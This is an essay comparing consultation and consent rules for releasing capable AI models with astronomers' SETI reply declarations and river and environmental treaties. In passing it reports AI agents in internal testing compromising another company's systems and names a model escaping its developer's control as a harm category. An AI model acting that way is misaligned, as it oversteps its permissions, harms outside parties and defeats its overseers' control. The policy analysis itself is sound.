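# Consultation and consent rules for releasing highly capable AI systems

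## What it means to consult others, or ask their consent, before a release

A consultation or consent rule requires anyone planning an action that will affect outsiders to first inform some of them, hear and weigh their views, or get their agreement, depending on the rule. River treaties and European trade law contain such rules. Under the astronomers' declarations, as restated by the International Academy of Astronautics (IAA), nobody should answer an extraterrestrial signal before international consultations have taken place. In 2026 governments and companies began to improvise such rules for releasing highly capable AI models. Releasing a model means making it usable by people outside the organisation that trained it.

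For example, a hypothetical developer (the company or body that trains a model and decides whether to release it) has four rivals and a new model. In testing, the model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. The developer wants to sell access to the model first and publish its weights later. The weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer.

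The invented model's test result is taken from Claude Mythos Preview, a real model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the British government test, a simulated 32-step attack that runs from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a later version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, so the invented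 model is strong but not the strongest. Sensible people could disagree about whether to release a model with this result.

### Notification, consultation and consent

Suppose the developer gets its test results on a Monday morning and could start selling the system that afternoon. What it may do that day depends on whether it must consult others or get their consent.

Notification requires a developer to tell others before it acts, but not to wait for an answer or consider one. A developer could meet this duty by sending a message at noon and opening sales at three.

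Consultation is a duty to tell others about a planned release, hear their views and consider them before acting. For example, a developer might send out its test results and release plan, but it can't begin sales until the people consulted have had a chance to respond and it has considered their responses. The developer still makes the decision, and it may go ahead even if everyone consulted objects.

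A consent requirement is a duty not to release a system until a named party agrees. As with consultation, the developer first sends the party the papers and keeps sales closed while it waits for an answer. But under a consent requirement, sales stay closed if the party refuses.

The Mekong River Commission's *Procedures for Notification, Prior Consultation and Agreement*, which its member states approved in 2003 for projects that draw on the river, contains all three duties. It sets stricter requirements when water is scarcer. A state that wants to use water from a tributary only has to notify the others. If it wants to use water from the main river within the basin during the dry season, it must consult them for six months. To pipe dry-season water from the main river out of the basin, it needs an agreement signed by every member of the joint committee. Under the procedures, consultation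 is "neither a right to veto the use" nor a right to go ahead without regard to the others.

Courts have also made the duty depend on the stakes. In a ruling that Bunch describes in *Americas Quarterly*, the judges held that states need only consult Indigenous peoples about small development projects but must obtain their consent for large ones, without defining small or large. According to Coyle's *From Consultation to Consent*, disagreement in Canada over which duty applies has led to destructive conflicts, both on the ground and in legal theory. Canadian law on the duty to consult generally refuses Indigenous communities a veto over land use, while a United Nations declaration provides for their prior informed consent.

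Proposals for AI also range from notification to approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) covers training runs rather than releases. Companies would first have to notify the government of a planned run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually get approval, as they do for rocket launches. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) would require a government licence from the start, and uses the American regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power as models.

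Of the three duties, consultation is the easiest to fake. British judges have had to decide when a public body has really consulted, and the leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). A London council had lost part of its funding for council tax relief. It asked residents how to share out a cut in the relief, and never mentioned that it could raise the tax or draw on its reserves instead. Only about 20 of 1,287 responses alluded to any other option. The court found the exercise unlawful and applied four tests:

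- The proposal must still be at a formative stage.
- The proposer must give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently.
- They must have adequate time.
- The proposer must conscientiously take their answers into account.

These tests bind British public authorities and would apply to an AI developer only if a rule adopted them. Under such a rule, a developer that had already announced a date for publishing its weights would fail the first test. A developer that asked which safeguards paid access should have, but left out the option of never publishing the weights, would repeat the council's mistake.

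### Waiting, deadlines and silence

A duty to consult is weak if it sets no timetable, because a developer could ask for comments at nine, read whatever had arrived by noon and release the model at one. Rule-makers therefore add a standstill, which bars the developer from releasing the model during the consultation, and a review window, which gives those consulted a fixed time to examine the model and respond.

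European Union law has an example of required consultation, described in the European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief*. A member state that drafts a technical regulation must send the draft to the Commission and wait three months before adopting it. If the Commission or another state submits a detailed opinion that the draft may create a trade barrier, the state must wait another three months for products or one month for services. A substantial change to the draft starts a new three-month wait. The state normally makes the final decision, although the Commission can block a draft for 12 to 18 months where the Union is legislating on the same subject.

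Every response window also needs a silence rule, which states whether the release may proceed if the time runs out without an answer. This rule can make a nominally weaker requirement stricter than a nominally stronger one. The table compares four rules for the invented developer, which sends out its papers on day 0.

| Rule | Day 0 | Day 31, no answer yet | Day 31, after a refusal or objection | After six months, refusal or objection unchanged |
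|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | May release | May release | May release | May release |
| Consultation with a six-month standstill | Must wait | Must wait | Must wait | May release, once it has weighed the objection |
| Consent within 30 days, silence counts as yes | Must wait | May release | Must not release | Must not release |
| Consent within 30 days, silence counts as no | Must wait | Must not release | Must not release | Must not release |

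The third rule is stronger than the second on paper because it includes a power to refuse, but its strength in practice depends on whether the party holding that power can finish its reviews within 30 days. Suppose, for illustration, that it finishes half its reviews on time and refuses one in five of those. It would stop 10 per cent of releases and approve 40 per cent, and the other half would go ahead after 30 days without a completed review. The consultation rule stops no release permanently, but it delays every release by six months, including harmless ones, which leaves time for someone to find a problem.

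The American AI Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, comes close to the third rule. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would give the National Security Agency its model for 30 days, with a possible 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government failed to finish the review in time. The argument for this exception is that a review with no time limit gives officials unlimited power that they never have to justify. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues for a maximum review period and release by default when it expires. A government that wanted a longer restriction would then have to name its legal authority and state its reasons. Her argument is persuasive for paid access, which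 the developer can shut off soon after a late warning, but weaker for released weights, which the developer cannot recall.

### Forms of release, and which of them can be undone

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. A rule about consultation or consent needs to distinguish only four forms of release. Internal use is not strictly a release, but it belongs in the comparison.

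| Form | Who can use the model | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated agents | Yes, by switching the model off |
| Limited access | Outside users whom the developer chooses | Yes, by closing their accounts |
| General access | Anyone who signs up or pays | Yes, at the cost of cutting off many customers |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files and has the computers to run them | No, because copies stay in other hands |

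The invented developer's plan follows a familiar sequence. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends that a developer start with a few selected users on servers it controls, where it can update or shut down every running copy, and publish weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. A software developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed much the same order, with research papers first, then hosted access, then weights. Researchers call the hosted stage structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as providing the model through an interface where the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

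Revocation works even for models with many customers. De Mooy recounts that a US export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026, affecting every downstream customer. After an open-weight release, access cannot be revoked. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could retrain the two open-weight models for harm and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

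The table simplifies in two places. Publishing a model's weights does not let everyone use it, because, as *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out, running it takes computing infrastructure that many people lack. Internal use can also harm outsiders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

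### Why irreversibility is the usual reason for asking first

If the invented developer opens paid access on Monday and a rival shows on Friday that the safeguards fail, the developer can close access that day. This doesn't undo the week's misuse, including any network break-ins, but it prevents more. If the developer had published the weights on Monday, the same objection would be useless because the weights could not be recalled. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that where a decision cannot be reversed, meaningful control exists only if someone can prevent or constrain it before its consequences become effectively irreversible. The plan therefore contains two decisions, opening paid access and publishing the weights, and the case for consulting others beforehand is much stronger for the second.

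Two objections limit the argument. The first is that waiting also causes losses that nobody can recover. The AI Security Institute notes that the skills it measured can also improve defence, so a six-month standstill may leave hospitals and water companies without a tool for finding their own weaknesses. The second is that a release changes little if equally capable weights are already public. OpenAI relied partly on this in 2025, when its tests suggested that at least one existing open model nearly matched its own on most biology evaluations, even after OpenAI had deliberately retrained that model for harm. Consultation about the invented developer's weights would protect very little if one of its four rivals had already published an equivalent model, but if none had, the first to publish would decide for all five developers and for everybody else.

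### What does not count as asking

Testing a model does not tell its developer whether others accept the release. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it invited outside reviewers, including the evaluation organisation METR, to examine how it had tested whether attackers could retrain the model into something dangerous. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted 9 and gave reasons for declining the others, and METR judged that the company had carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth. This has some features of a good consultation, since the experts came in early and got reasoned replies. But OpenAI had limited the reviewers to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not evaluate whether the weights should be released.

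Publishing a safety report is at most notification. According to a summary from the office of US Representative Trahan, a discussion draft of a federal bill would have developers publish their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If a report comes out at the same time as the model, its readers can no longer affect the decision to deploy it, though a later consultation about releasing the model's weights could draw on the report.

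Economists might first suggest making developers pay for harm afterwards, as a substitute for consultation or consent. The prospect of a large bill gives a developer a reason to take care, and that may be enough where harm is modest, traceable and purely financial. Harm from an attack using a copied model could be none of these. The attacker runs the weights on private machines, so the victim may never learn which model did the damage, and the loss could exceed everything the developer owns. Compensation also leaves the copies in use.

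### The questions that any such rule must answer

A consultation or consent rule must first define what it covers. The developer must be able to tell, preferably before it spends months on a model, whether success in 3 of 10 test runs brings the release under the rule, and whether paid access and open weights count as one release or two. The rule must also say who is asked and what they are shown. A rival can say little of use after seeing only a one-page summary, but sharing the weights would give it the product. Finally, the rule must set when the response period starts, how long it can last, and what happens if someone doesn't reply.

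Leaving these open has practical consequences. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), issued in June, led to a voluntary American review framework. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Being consulted about a release does not necessarily include the power to block it, and that power can be very narrow. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill, circulated by Anthropic, under which only the Department of Commerce, and not the four rivals, could block a release, and only by persuading a federal judge. The foreseeable harm would have to exceed a billion dollars, or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

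Last, somebody must decide what happens when the rules are broken. A Senate bill, in an unofficial copy at congress.wiki, would bar developers that had not complied from deployment and fine them at least $1 million for each day of violation. In the European Union, national courts can decline to apply a regulation that a state adopted during the standstill, which removes the reason to adopt it early. Haringey's residents won their case, but the Supreme Court did not order a new consultation because it thought that would be disproportionate. Under the Mekong procedures, if a state fails to submit the documents for a consultation, the joint committee will ask for them.

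## The astronomers' rules on sending signals, and how they have been kept

In 1989, astronomers engaged in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) adopted a rule against answering an extraterrestrial signal before international consultations. The rule is untested because nobody has yet confirmed such a signal. People have sent messages into space without waiting for a signal, a practice known as messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), but the rule doesn't cover those messages.

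### Four texts in 37 years

The original rule is in the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning Activities Following the Detection of Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1989), a voluntary agreement among people and institutions involved in the search. Most of it concerns notification. Someone who thinks they have found a signal should tell their own national authorities and the other parties to the declaration, who can check the signal. If the evidence looks credible, they should then tell astronomers worldwide, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and seven scientific and technical bodies. Consultation comes up only in the eighth principle, under which nobody should respond until "appropriate international consultations have taken place". The principle doesn't name anyone to consult and leaves the procedure to a separate agreement.

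The *Draft Declaration of Principles Concerning Sending Communications with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1995), proposed by the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, is addressed to States instead of astronomers. It calls for consultations in the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space and other organisations, open to any interested State and aimed at recommendations that reflect a consensus. The General Assembly would then consider deciding for itself whether to send a message and what it should contain. States should not send anything before the consultations have taken place, or help anyone who ignores the principles. The draft applies whether or not extraterrestrials have sent a message first. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025), the UN space committee received both this text and the earlier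 one in 2000. The 1995 text is still a draft.

In 2010 the academy replaced the 1989 declaration with a shorter one, reproduced in the SETI Institute's *Protocols for an ETI Signal Detection*. On paper its reply clause is the strictest of the four. Signatories would not respond to a confirmed signal "without first seeking guidance and consent" from a broadly representative international body, such as the United Nations. Read literally, this would let an astronomer reply after asking for consent and being refused. The drafters presumably meant that signatories must also get the consent, and a rule for AI releases would be clearer if it said "obtaining" instead of "seeking".

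The current text, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, no longer contains the word "consent". Under it, SETI practitioners should cooperate with international consultations, held through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, on whether to reply and what to say. It adds, "Pending the outcome of such consultations, no reply should be sent." This standstill has no time limit, so if the consultations never reach an outcome, nobody should ever reply. If they end with advice against replying, the declaration does not forbid a reply after that. Like the 1989 text, it leaves the consultation procedure to a separate agreement.

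| Text | Whom it addresses | What triggers the standstill | Whom to consult | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | People and institutions that join | Any signal or other evidence | Not named | Not stated |
| 1995 draft | States | Any plan to send a message | UN space committee, other organisations, interested States | The UN General Assembly, if it takes on the role |
| 2010 | Signatories | A confirmed signal | A broadly representative body, such as the UN | That body, by giving or refusing consent |
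| 2026 | SETI practitioners, with no signatures | A confirmed detection | The UN and other broadly representative bodies | Not stated |

The reply clause changed several times during the latest revision. Garrett and colleagues, who led the work, report that their October 2024 draft was stronger than the 2010 text and that they offered a less stringent version in August 2025. They settled on the final wording that September, and the academy adopted it. They also decided that nobody would sign the declaration, because they wanted everyone in the field to share responsibility for it. Because nobody has personally promised to follow the rule, it is harder to hold a particular observatory to it.

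In August 2025 the drafters invited more than 350 people to comment on the revision within three weeks, and 30 of them filled in the main form. In its June 2026 press release, the academy nevertheless described the update as having "involved more than 350 SETI researchers and practitioners", apparently counting the invitations. An AI developer could overstate its own consultation in the same way, so a rule should require it to report both how many people it asked and how many answered.

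Under the 2010 declaration, researchers were not to disclose a candidate signal prematurely while they were still checking it, and this rule has been tested in practice. Garrett told Cooper (2026), in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI*, that a candidate called BLC-1, which turned out to be radio interference from Earth, appeared in *The Guardian* before it appeared in the journal *Nature*. He added that such news is hard to keep secret even in a small group. The 2026 text allows for this by letting researchers discuss a candidate during checks if they need to dispel rumours.

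### What a reply now requires

Some press reports have made the new declaration sound much stronger than it is. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Humanity's Reply Button Locked* announced a ban on answering alien signals "Without UN Approval". Cooper noted that the academy has no legal power to forbid anything, but he too wrote that nobody should reply until a decision had been made through the United Nations. The declaration requires consultation through the United Nations and other bodies, but it doesn't mention a vote or give any of them the power to approve or refuse a reply.

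Astronomers who make a discovery should have the opportunity to announce it first, and the United Nations Secretary-General is one of the people they must promptly tell. IBTimes UK also reported, incorrectly, that they may not announce a discovery until it has gone through United Nations channels.

The declaration may also fail to cover the person who detects a signal. Its reply clause is addressed to SETI practitioners, but Garrett told Cooper that the discoverer will more than likely be someone who notices an anomaly in the data while looking for something else. That person may never have heard of the declaration. A rule for AI that covered only the members of an industry association would have the same weakness if a newcomer trained the model.

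### Messages sent without a signal

The second footnote of the 2026 declaration excludes messages sent before a confirmed detection as a "separate and distinct subject". Every message sent so far has been of this kind, so the declaration regulates only messages that nobody has yet been able to send. The 1995 draft would have covered messages sent either before or after a detection.

The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent the best-known message on 16 November 1974. Cornell University ran the observatory, which had just come through a long renovation. Sobel, who worked at Cornell at the time, recalls that her colleague Jane Allen wanted to mark the reopening with a grand gesture and asked her boss, the astronomer Frank Drake, whether the telescope could send as well as receive. According to Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message*, some 200 to 250 guests attended the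 ceremony at which the new transmitter sent the message. The target was a star cluster about 25,000 light years away, so nobody expected an answer.

The debate over whether to send the Arecibo message began only after it had been sent. Within days Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that any creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry". Accounts differ on what he asked the International Astronomical Union to do. The Independent reports that he wanted a ban on future messages, while David Darling's website says he requested a resolution condemning them. Drake replied that it was too late to worry. Michael Michaud, an American diplomat, proposed a public discussion of the benefits and risks.

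Later senders chose nearer stars. A radar telescope at Evpatoria, in Crimea, sent three sets of messages between 1999 and 2003. In June 2013 Lone Signal, a crowdfunded company with three employees, began sending messages from the public, each up to 144 characters long, to a star 17.6 light years away. In October 2017 METI International, a group led by the psychologist Douglas Vakoch, worked with the Sónar music festival in Barcelona to send music and a short scientific tutorial from a Norwegian radar station to Luyten's Star, about 12 light years away. An answer could arrive in the early 2040s. The organisers announced the transmission the month after they sent it.

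There is no public record of a consultation through the United Nations, or any comparable body, before any of these transmissions. In 1974 no rule required one. By 1999 the 1989 declaration was in force, but its standstill applied only to responses, and the draft that would have covered the later messages had no force. The senders therefore broke no rule, but their record suggests how people with transmitters behave when consultation is optional.

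### Why the two camps disagree

In February 2015 a group that included Elon Musk and the science fiction author David Brin signed a statement calling for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sent another message. Their case is that a message can't be recalled, and any harm it brings will fall on people who never agreed to it. If every group with a transmitter decides for itself, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. *Shouting in the Jungle* (Shuch and Almár, 2007) reproduces an earlier email in which Brin argued that if advanced civilisations are keeping quiet, they may know something we don't.

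The usual reply is that Earth is already detectable. Its radio signals have been leaking into space for about a century, and a sufficiently good telescope could see its city lights or detect signs of life in its atmosphere. The radio part of this argument is weaker than it seems. Shuch and Almár calculated that, at a wavelength of 21 centimetres, even a receiver at the nearest star would need a dish about 45 kilometres across to separate Earth from the Sun. Some radar beams outshine the Sun, but only briefly and in narrow directions. The argument from city lights and the atmosphere is harder to dismiss, because neither depends on anyone sending a signal.

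A simple formula helps to show what the argument would prove. Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending a message as

U = p × M − C

where p is the chance that someone detects it, M is the expected value of their response, and C is the cost of sending. M can be negative, and the dispute is mostly about whether it is. If others already know about Earth, a message hardly changes the chance of detection, so it can't do much harm. But then it can't do much good either. To justify the cost, the senders must believe that a message changes what the recipients do, perhaps by showing that humans want to talk. A message that can change their behaviour for the better might also change it for the worse.

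Another objection is that requiring consultation before sending signals amounts to a ban. Haqq-Misra argues that we can't know whether contact would help or harm us until we find extraterrestrials, so a moratorium that lasts until we know the risk would last until we find them. He was Lone Signal's chief science officer, so he had a stake in the question.

Haqq-Misra also offers a formal proof that the question of whether contact is dangerous is undecidable, but the proof fails. It relies on the halting problem, the problem of finding one procedure that can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that studies all the evidence about contact and stops only if it reaches an answer, so that asking whether contact is dangerous becomes asking whether this program stops. But many easy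 questions can be put in the same form. One could write a program that stops only when it has worked out whether 7 is prime, and it would stop almost at once. Turing's result rules out a method that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular question is unanswerable.

Even without the proof, astronomers may well learn nothing decisive about the risk for centuries, and a rule that required certainty would in effect forbid messages for all that time. But consultation doesn't require certainty, because people can hear the arguments and vote while still unsure. The objection therefore applies to a moratorium with no end date and no way of reaching a decision, such as the standstill in the 2026 declaration.

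A small group of experts might find it easier to decide, since they could meet within a month and would understand the physics. Critics call this paternalism, because a few specialists would be deciding what risks everyone else may run and what humanity should say to extraterrestrials. Expertise in radio astronomy doesn't settle either question. Garrett told Cooper something similar, that scientists are no better placed than anyone else to decide what should follow a discovery. Leaving the choice to whoever owns a transmitter, however, gives it to an even smaller group that nobody chose.

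Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, has pointed out that both camps accept consultation but disagree about the level at which it should happen. It could be anything from a workshop of specialists to a debate in the General Assembly. Even Haqq-Misra, who rejects a moratorium now, proposes that all messaging should stop for a global discussion once anyone detects extraterrestrials. An AI developer and its critics could likewise both sign a rule requiring consultation while one side has in mind a call to three outside experts and the other a vote of governments.

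### Scoring a transmission

A rule on messages needs a threshold, because it would be absurd to consult the world about every radar pulse. In *The San Marino Scale*, Almár and Shuch (2005) proposed a score from 1 to 10 for how much a transmission exposes Earth. They suggested that anyone planning a transmission above some level should first hold discussions and seek a consensus. The score adds one number for the signal's strength to another for its character. The table gives the points from their 2007 revision.

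| Points | Strength, compared with the Sun at the same frequency | Character |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About equal | – |
| 1 | 10 times | A beacon with no message, such as planetary radar |
| 2 | 100 times | A sustained message aimed at no particular star |
| 3 | 1,000 times | A signal aimed at chosen stars at a chosen time |
| 4 | 10,000 times | A continuous broadband message |
| 5 | More than 100,000 times | A reply to senders who do not yet know about us |

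The Evpatoria messages, for example, score 4 points for signal strength, because their signal was about 10,000 times stronger than the quiet Sun, according to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel. They score 3 more for targeting specific stars. The total of 7 counts as "high" and matches the value the scale's inventors gave them.

The score doesn't measure danger, since it leaves out whether anyone is listening and what they might do. Adding the two columns is arbitrary, as Shuch and Almár partly concede. A very strong radar pulse with no message scores 6, while a reply no brighter than the Sun scores 5, though most people would want a say in the reply and not in the radar pulse. The categories can also change. The 2005 version listed Evpatoria as an example of a 2-point message in an arbitrary direction.

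Shuch and Almár suggested that regulators could ignore scores of 1 or 2, that 9 or 10 might justify regulation or a temporary moratorium, and that scores in between needed case-by-case judgement. Under their table, a message aimed at chosen stars can never score more than 8, however powerful the transmitter, so the messages that caused the dispute could never reach the range that might justify a moratorium. Anyone who designs a scoring system for AI models should score past releases before setting the thresholds, to check that the cases people worry about can receive the highest scores.

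The academy's committee adopted the scale in September 2007. The IAA SETI Permanent Committee's *The San Marino Scale* says the committee adopted it as "an accepted tool for analysis", so no score obliges anyone to consult. The 2026 declaration doesn't mention the scale.

### The astronomer and the AI developer

The astronomers wrote their rule for someone who has found a signal and could answer it. The table compares that person with the hypothetical developer and its four rivals.

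| | Astronomer with a confirmed signal | AI developer with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Who else could act | Anyone with a strong transmitter, once the data are public | Any rival with a similar model |
| Cost of a six-month wait | Very small | Lost sales, and defenders go without the tool |
| Moment of decision | One transmission | Several steps, from internal use to open weights |
| Pressure from rivals | The wish to answer first | Competition for customers |
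| Profit | Little or none | A main reason to release |
| Can the actor undo it? | No | Yes for paid access, no for open weights |

The declaration also requires discoverers to publish their data promptly once they have confirmed a signal, so the decision to reply doesn't stay with them alone and a standstill is harder to keep. Other people would know where to point a transmitter, and Lone Signal needed only three employees to run one. An AI developer can keep control of its own model by keeping the weights private while it consults, but it can't stop a rival from training another.

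Astronomers lose almost nothing by waiting to send a signal. A signal takes about 12 years to reach Luyten's Star, so six months of consultation would add about 2 per cent to the 24-year round trip. For the star cluster that Arecibo targeted, the same delay would add a thousandth of 1 per cent. An AI developer could lose customers to a rival in those six months while still paying salaries and computing bills. Even with so little to lose from waiting, the astronomers have not written their consultation procedure in 37 years. An AI rule that left its procedure for later would probably do worse, because some of the people writing the procedure would profit from the delay.

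It is also easier to say when an astronomer's duty to consult begins, because a transmission is a single event, although outsiders may hear about it only afterwards, as they did with Luyten's Star. An AI developer moves towards release in stages, and at each stage it can claim that the real decision is still to come or has already been made. A rule for AI therefore has to specify which step the developer must not take without consulting first, and the astronomers' texts contain no guidance on that.

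The developer has the advantage of being able to learn as it goes. If a message to Luyten's Star was a mistake, nobody on Earth would find out for more than two decades, and by then other messages would be on their way. A developer that opens access to a few customers may see within weeks whether people are getting round the safeguards, and it can show that evidence to those it consults about releasing the weights.

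## Rules from biology and international law that set deadlines and refusals

The astronomers have never had to run the consultation their declarations call for. Five cases in which governments and biologists dealt with real dams, crops and experiments help with points the astronomers left open. The oldest is a dispute between France and Spain over whether a neighbour who must be consulted can also refuse.

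### Lake Lanoux: a right to be heard without a veto

Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees and drains into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain. In 1950 Électricité de France, the French power company, applied to generate electricity by diverting the lake's water into a different valley. A tunnel would bring water from another river back to the Carol before the border. The lake supplied about a quarter of the Carol's flow. A footnote in an abridged text of the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957) puts the number of Spanish farmers using the river at 18,000. Spain argued that France could not start the works without its agreement.

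An 1866 act required France and Spain to notify each other of works that might change a shared river, so that people downstream could make claims in time. Spain argued that this duty to notify implied a duty to reach agreement. In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), a five-member arbitral tribunal rejected that reading. If the two countries had wanted to require agreement, they would not have needed to mention notice, since a state can't agree to works it has never heard of. Requiring agreement would also have given Spain a "right of veto" over what France did on French soil if the two never agreed. States can accept such a limit, but the tribunal wanted clear and convincing evidence that these two had, and it found none. An AI rule meant to require consent should therefore include that requirement in its text, because a court may decline to infer it from a duty to notify or consult.

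The arbitrators held that France still had to consider every Spanish interest the works might affect, including interests that no legal right protected. It also had to satisfy them as far as its own aims allowed, and show that it genuinely wanted to reconcile the two sides. The arbitrators said a state could breach such a duty by, among other things, breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals.

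The arbitrators then judged France by how much it had changed its plan. France had first offered compensation without returning any water, then a partial return, then a full one in 1954. In 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year, and in March 1956 it offered to time the flow for the irrigation season and keep a reserve for dry years. Spain's delegation replied that it couldn't consider any plan that took the water out of its natural course. The arbitrators found that France had met its duty. Comparing an AI developer's earlier and later plans in the same way would be a useful first check, although an unchanged plan doesn't prove bad faith, since the objections may have been weak.

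France lost on one point that matters for AI. In 1954 it had claimed that the notice clause didn't apply because it would return all the water, so nobody in Spain could suffer. The Arbitral Tribunal held that the state proposing the works can't be the only judge of whether they might affect its neighbour. A developer makes the same claim when it decides from its own tests that a release is harmless, so it has nobody to consult.

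The case also shows that a standstill with no end date can lapse if talks fail. In 1949 France and Spain agreed to leave the lake as it was until both decided otherwise, and a joint commission of engineers was to study the question. Read literally, the promise would have stopped France until Spain agreed. The arbitrators held that it lapsed once the commission failed, because a temporary measure to support talks would otherwise have become a permanent veto. France was more careful in November 1955, when it gave a new commission three months and announced that it would then resume its freedom of action. The commission reached no agreement, and the works resumed on 3 April 1956.

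The arbitrators did not fault France for going ahead during the dispute, because a state need not suspend its plans unless it has promised to. When they ruled in November 1957, France had largely finished the works but had not yet diverted any water. If France had lost, it could have left the water in its old course. A developer that published its weights during an appeal could not take them back, so a standstill for open weights needs to last until the appeal is over.

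After winning the case, France still signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* with Spain in July 1958. The agreement guaranteed the return of the water, set up a joint commission with three members from each side, and let Spain name an official with free access to the installations at all times. A 1970 amendment moved the return of the water to May onwards, close to the timing that Spain had refused to discuss in 1956.

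### Espoo: a list that starts the process

France and Spain had argued about whether the works affected Spain at all. A later treaty, which states adopted in Espoo, Finland, in 1991, tries to reduce such arguments with a list. It came into force in 1997 and has 45 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The text is in the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017).

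The list has 22 entries. Some set numerical thresholds that anyone can check: power stations with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres, farms with more than 85,000 places for broiler chickens. Others rely on words such as "large" dams and "major" wind farms. A listed activity starts the process only if it is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The state where the project would be built makes that judgement first, so the list only partly solves the problem it was meant to solve.

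A neighbouring state that thinks it should have received notice can demand information and talks. If the two states still disagree about the likely harm, either can send the question to a commission of three experts. Each state appoints one, and those two choose the third, from outside both countries, as president. The commission should give its opinion within two months, or four with an extension, but in practice it can take far longer. In 2004 Romania asked for an inquiry into a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta, and the commission found in Romania's favour in 2006.

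Once the treaty applies, the acting state must notify its neighbour as early as possible, and no later than it tells its own public. The notice describes the project and the kind of decision ahead, and sets a reasonable deadline for the neighbour to say whether it wants to take part. If the neighbour declines or doesn't answer, the treaty's later steps no longer apply and the acting state can continue under its own law. A neighbour that misses the deadline can't regain its place in the process by answering late.

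A neighbour that answers in time can ask for a good deal:

- It receives the environmental assessment, which must cover reasonable alternatives, including not building at all, and admit gaps in knowledge.
- Its public gets the same opportunity to take part as the public of the acting state.
- It can discuss ways to reduce the harm, and monitoring at the acting state's expense, over a period that the two states agree at the start.
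- It receives the final decision with the reasons for it.

The acting state must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, but it can still build the project over its neighbour's objection. If important new information about the harm appears after the decision but before work starts, either state can demand new consultations on whether to revise the decision. An AI rule could include a similar clause for the period between opening paid access to a model and publishing its weights.

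Two other clauses would cause problems if rules for AI releases copied them. The treaty excludes effects "exclusively of a global nature", since it deals with harm that one state's project does to another state's territory. A power station's location shows which neighbouring states it might affect, but published weights can reach every country with an internet connection on the same day. A rule that required notice only to affected states would therefore require notice to nearly all states or, on a narrow reading, to none. The treaty also lets states protect commercial secrets and national security information under their own laws. An AI developer could classify most of a dangerous-capability evaluation as one or the other.

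Enforcement is mild. UNECE describes the compliance review as "non-adversarial and assistance-oriented", and a state must submit to the International Court of Justice or to arbitration only if it has accepted that in advance. In 2008 the treaty's members found that Ukraine had broken the rules over the Danube canal, but Ukraine had already opened the first stage by then. The rule on withdrawal is stricter, because a state that leaves the treaty must still complete any consultation for which it has already sent a notice.

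### Cartagena: consent with a clock

The Cartagena Protocol lets states refuse, which Spain could not do. It covers living modified organisms, which have new combinations of genes made by modern biotechnology. Its text is in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Adoption of the Cartagena Protocol and interim arrangements* (2000). Before an exporter first sends such an organism to a country for release into the environment, the importing state must receive written notice and have the chance to decide whether to accept it. The protocol calls this advance informed agreement.

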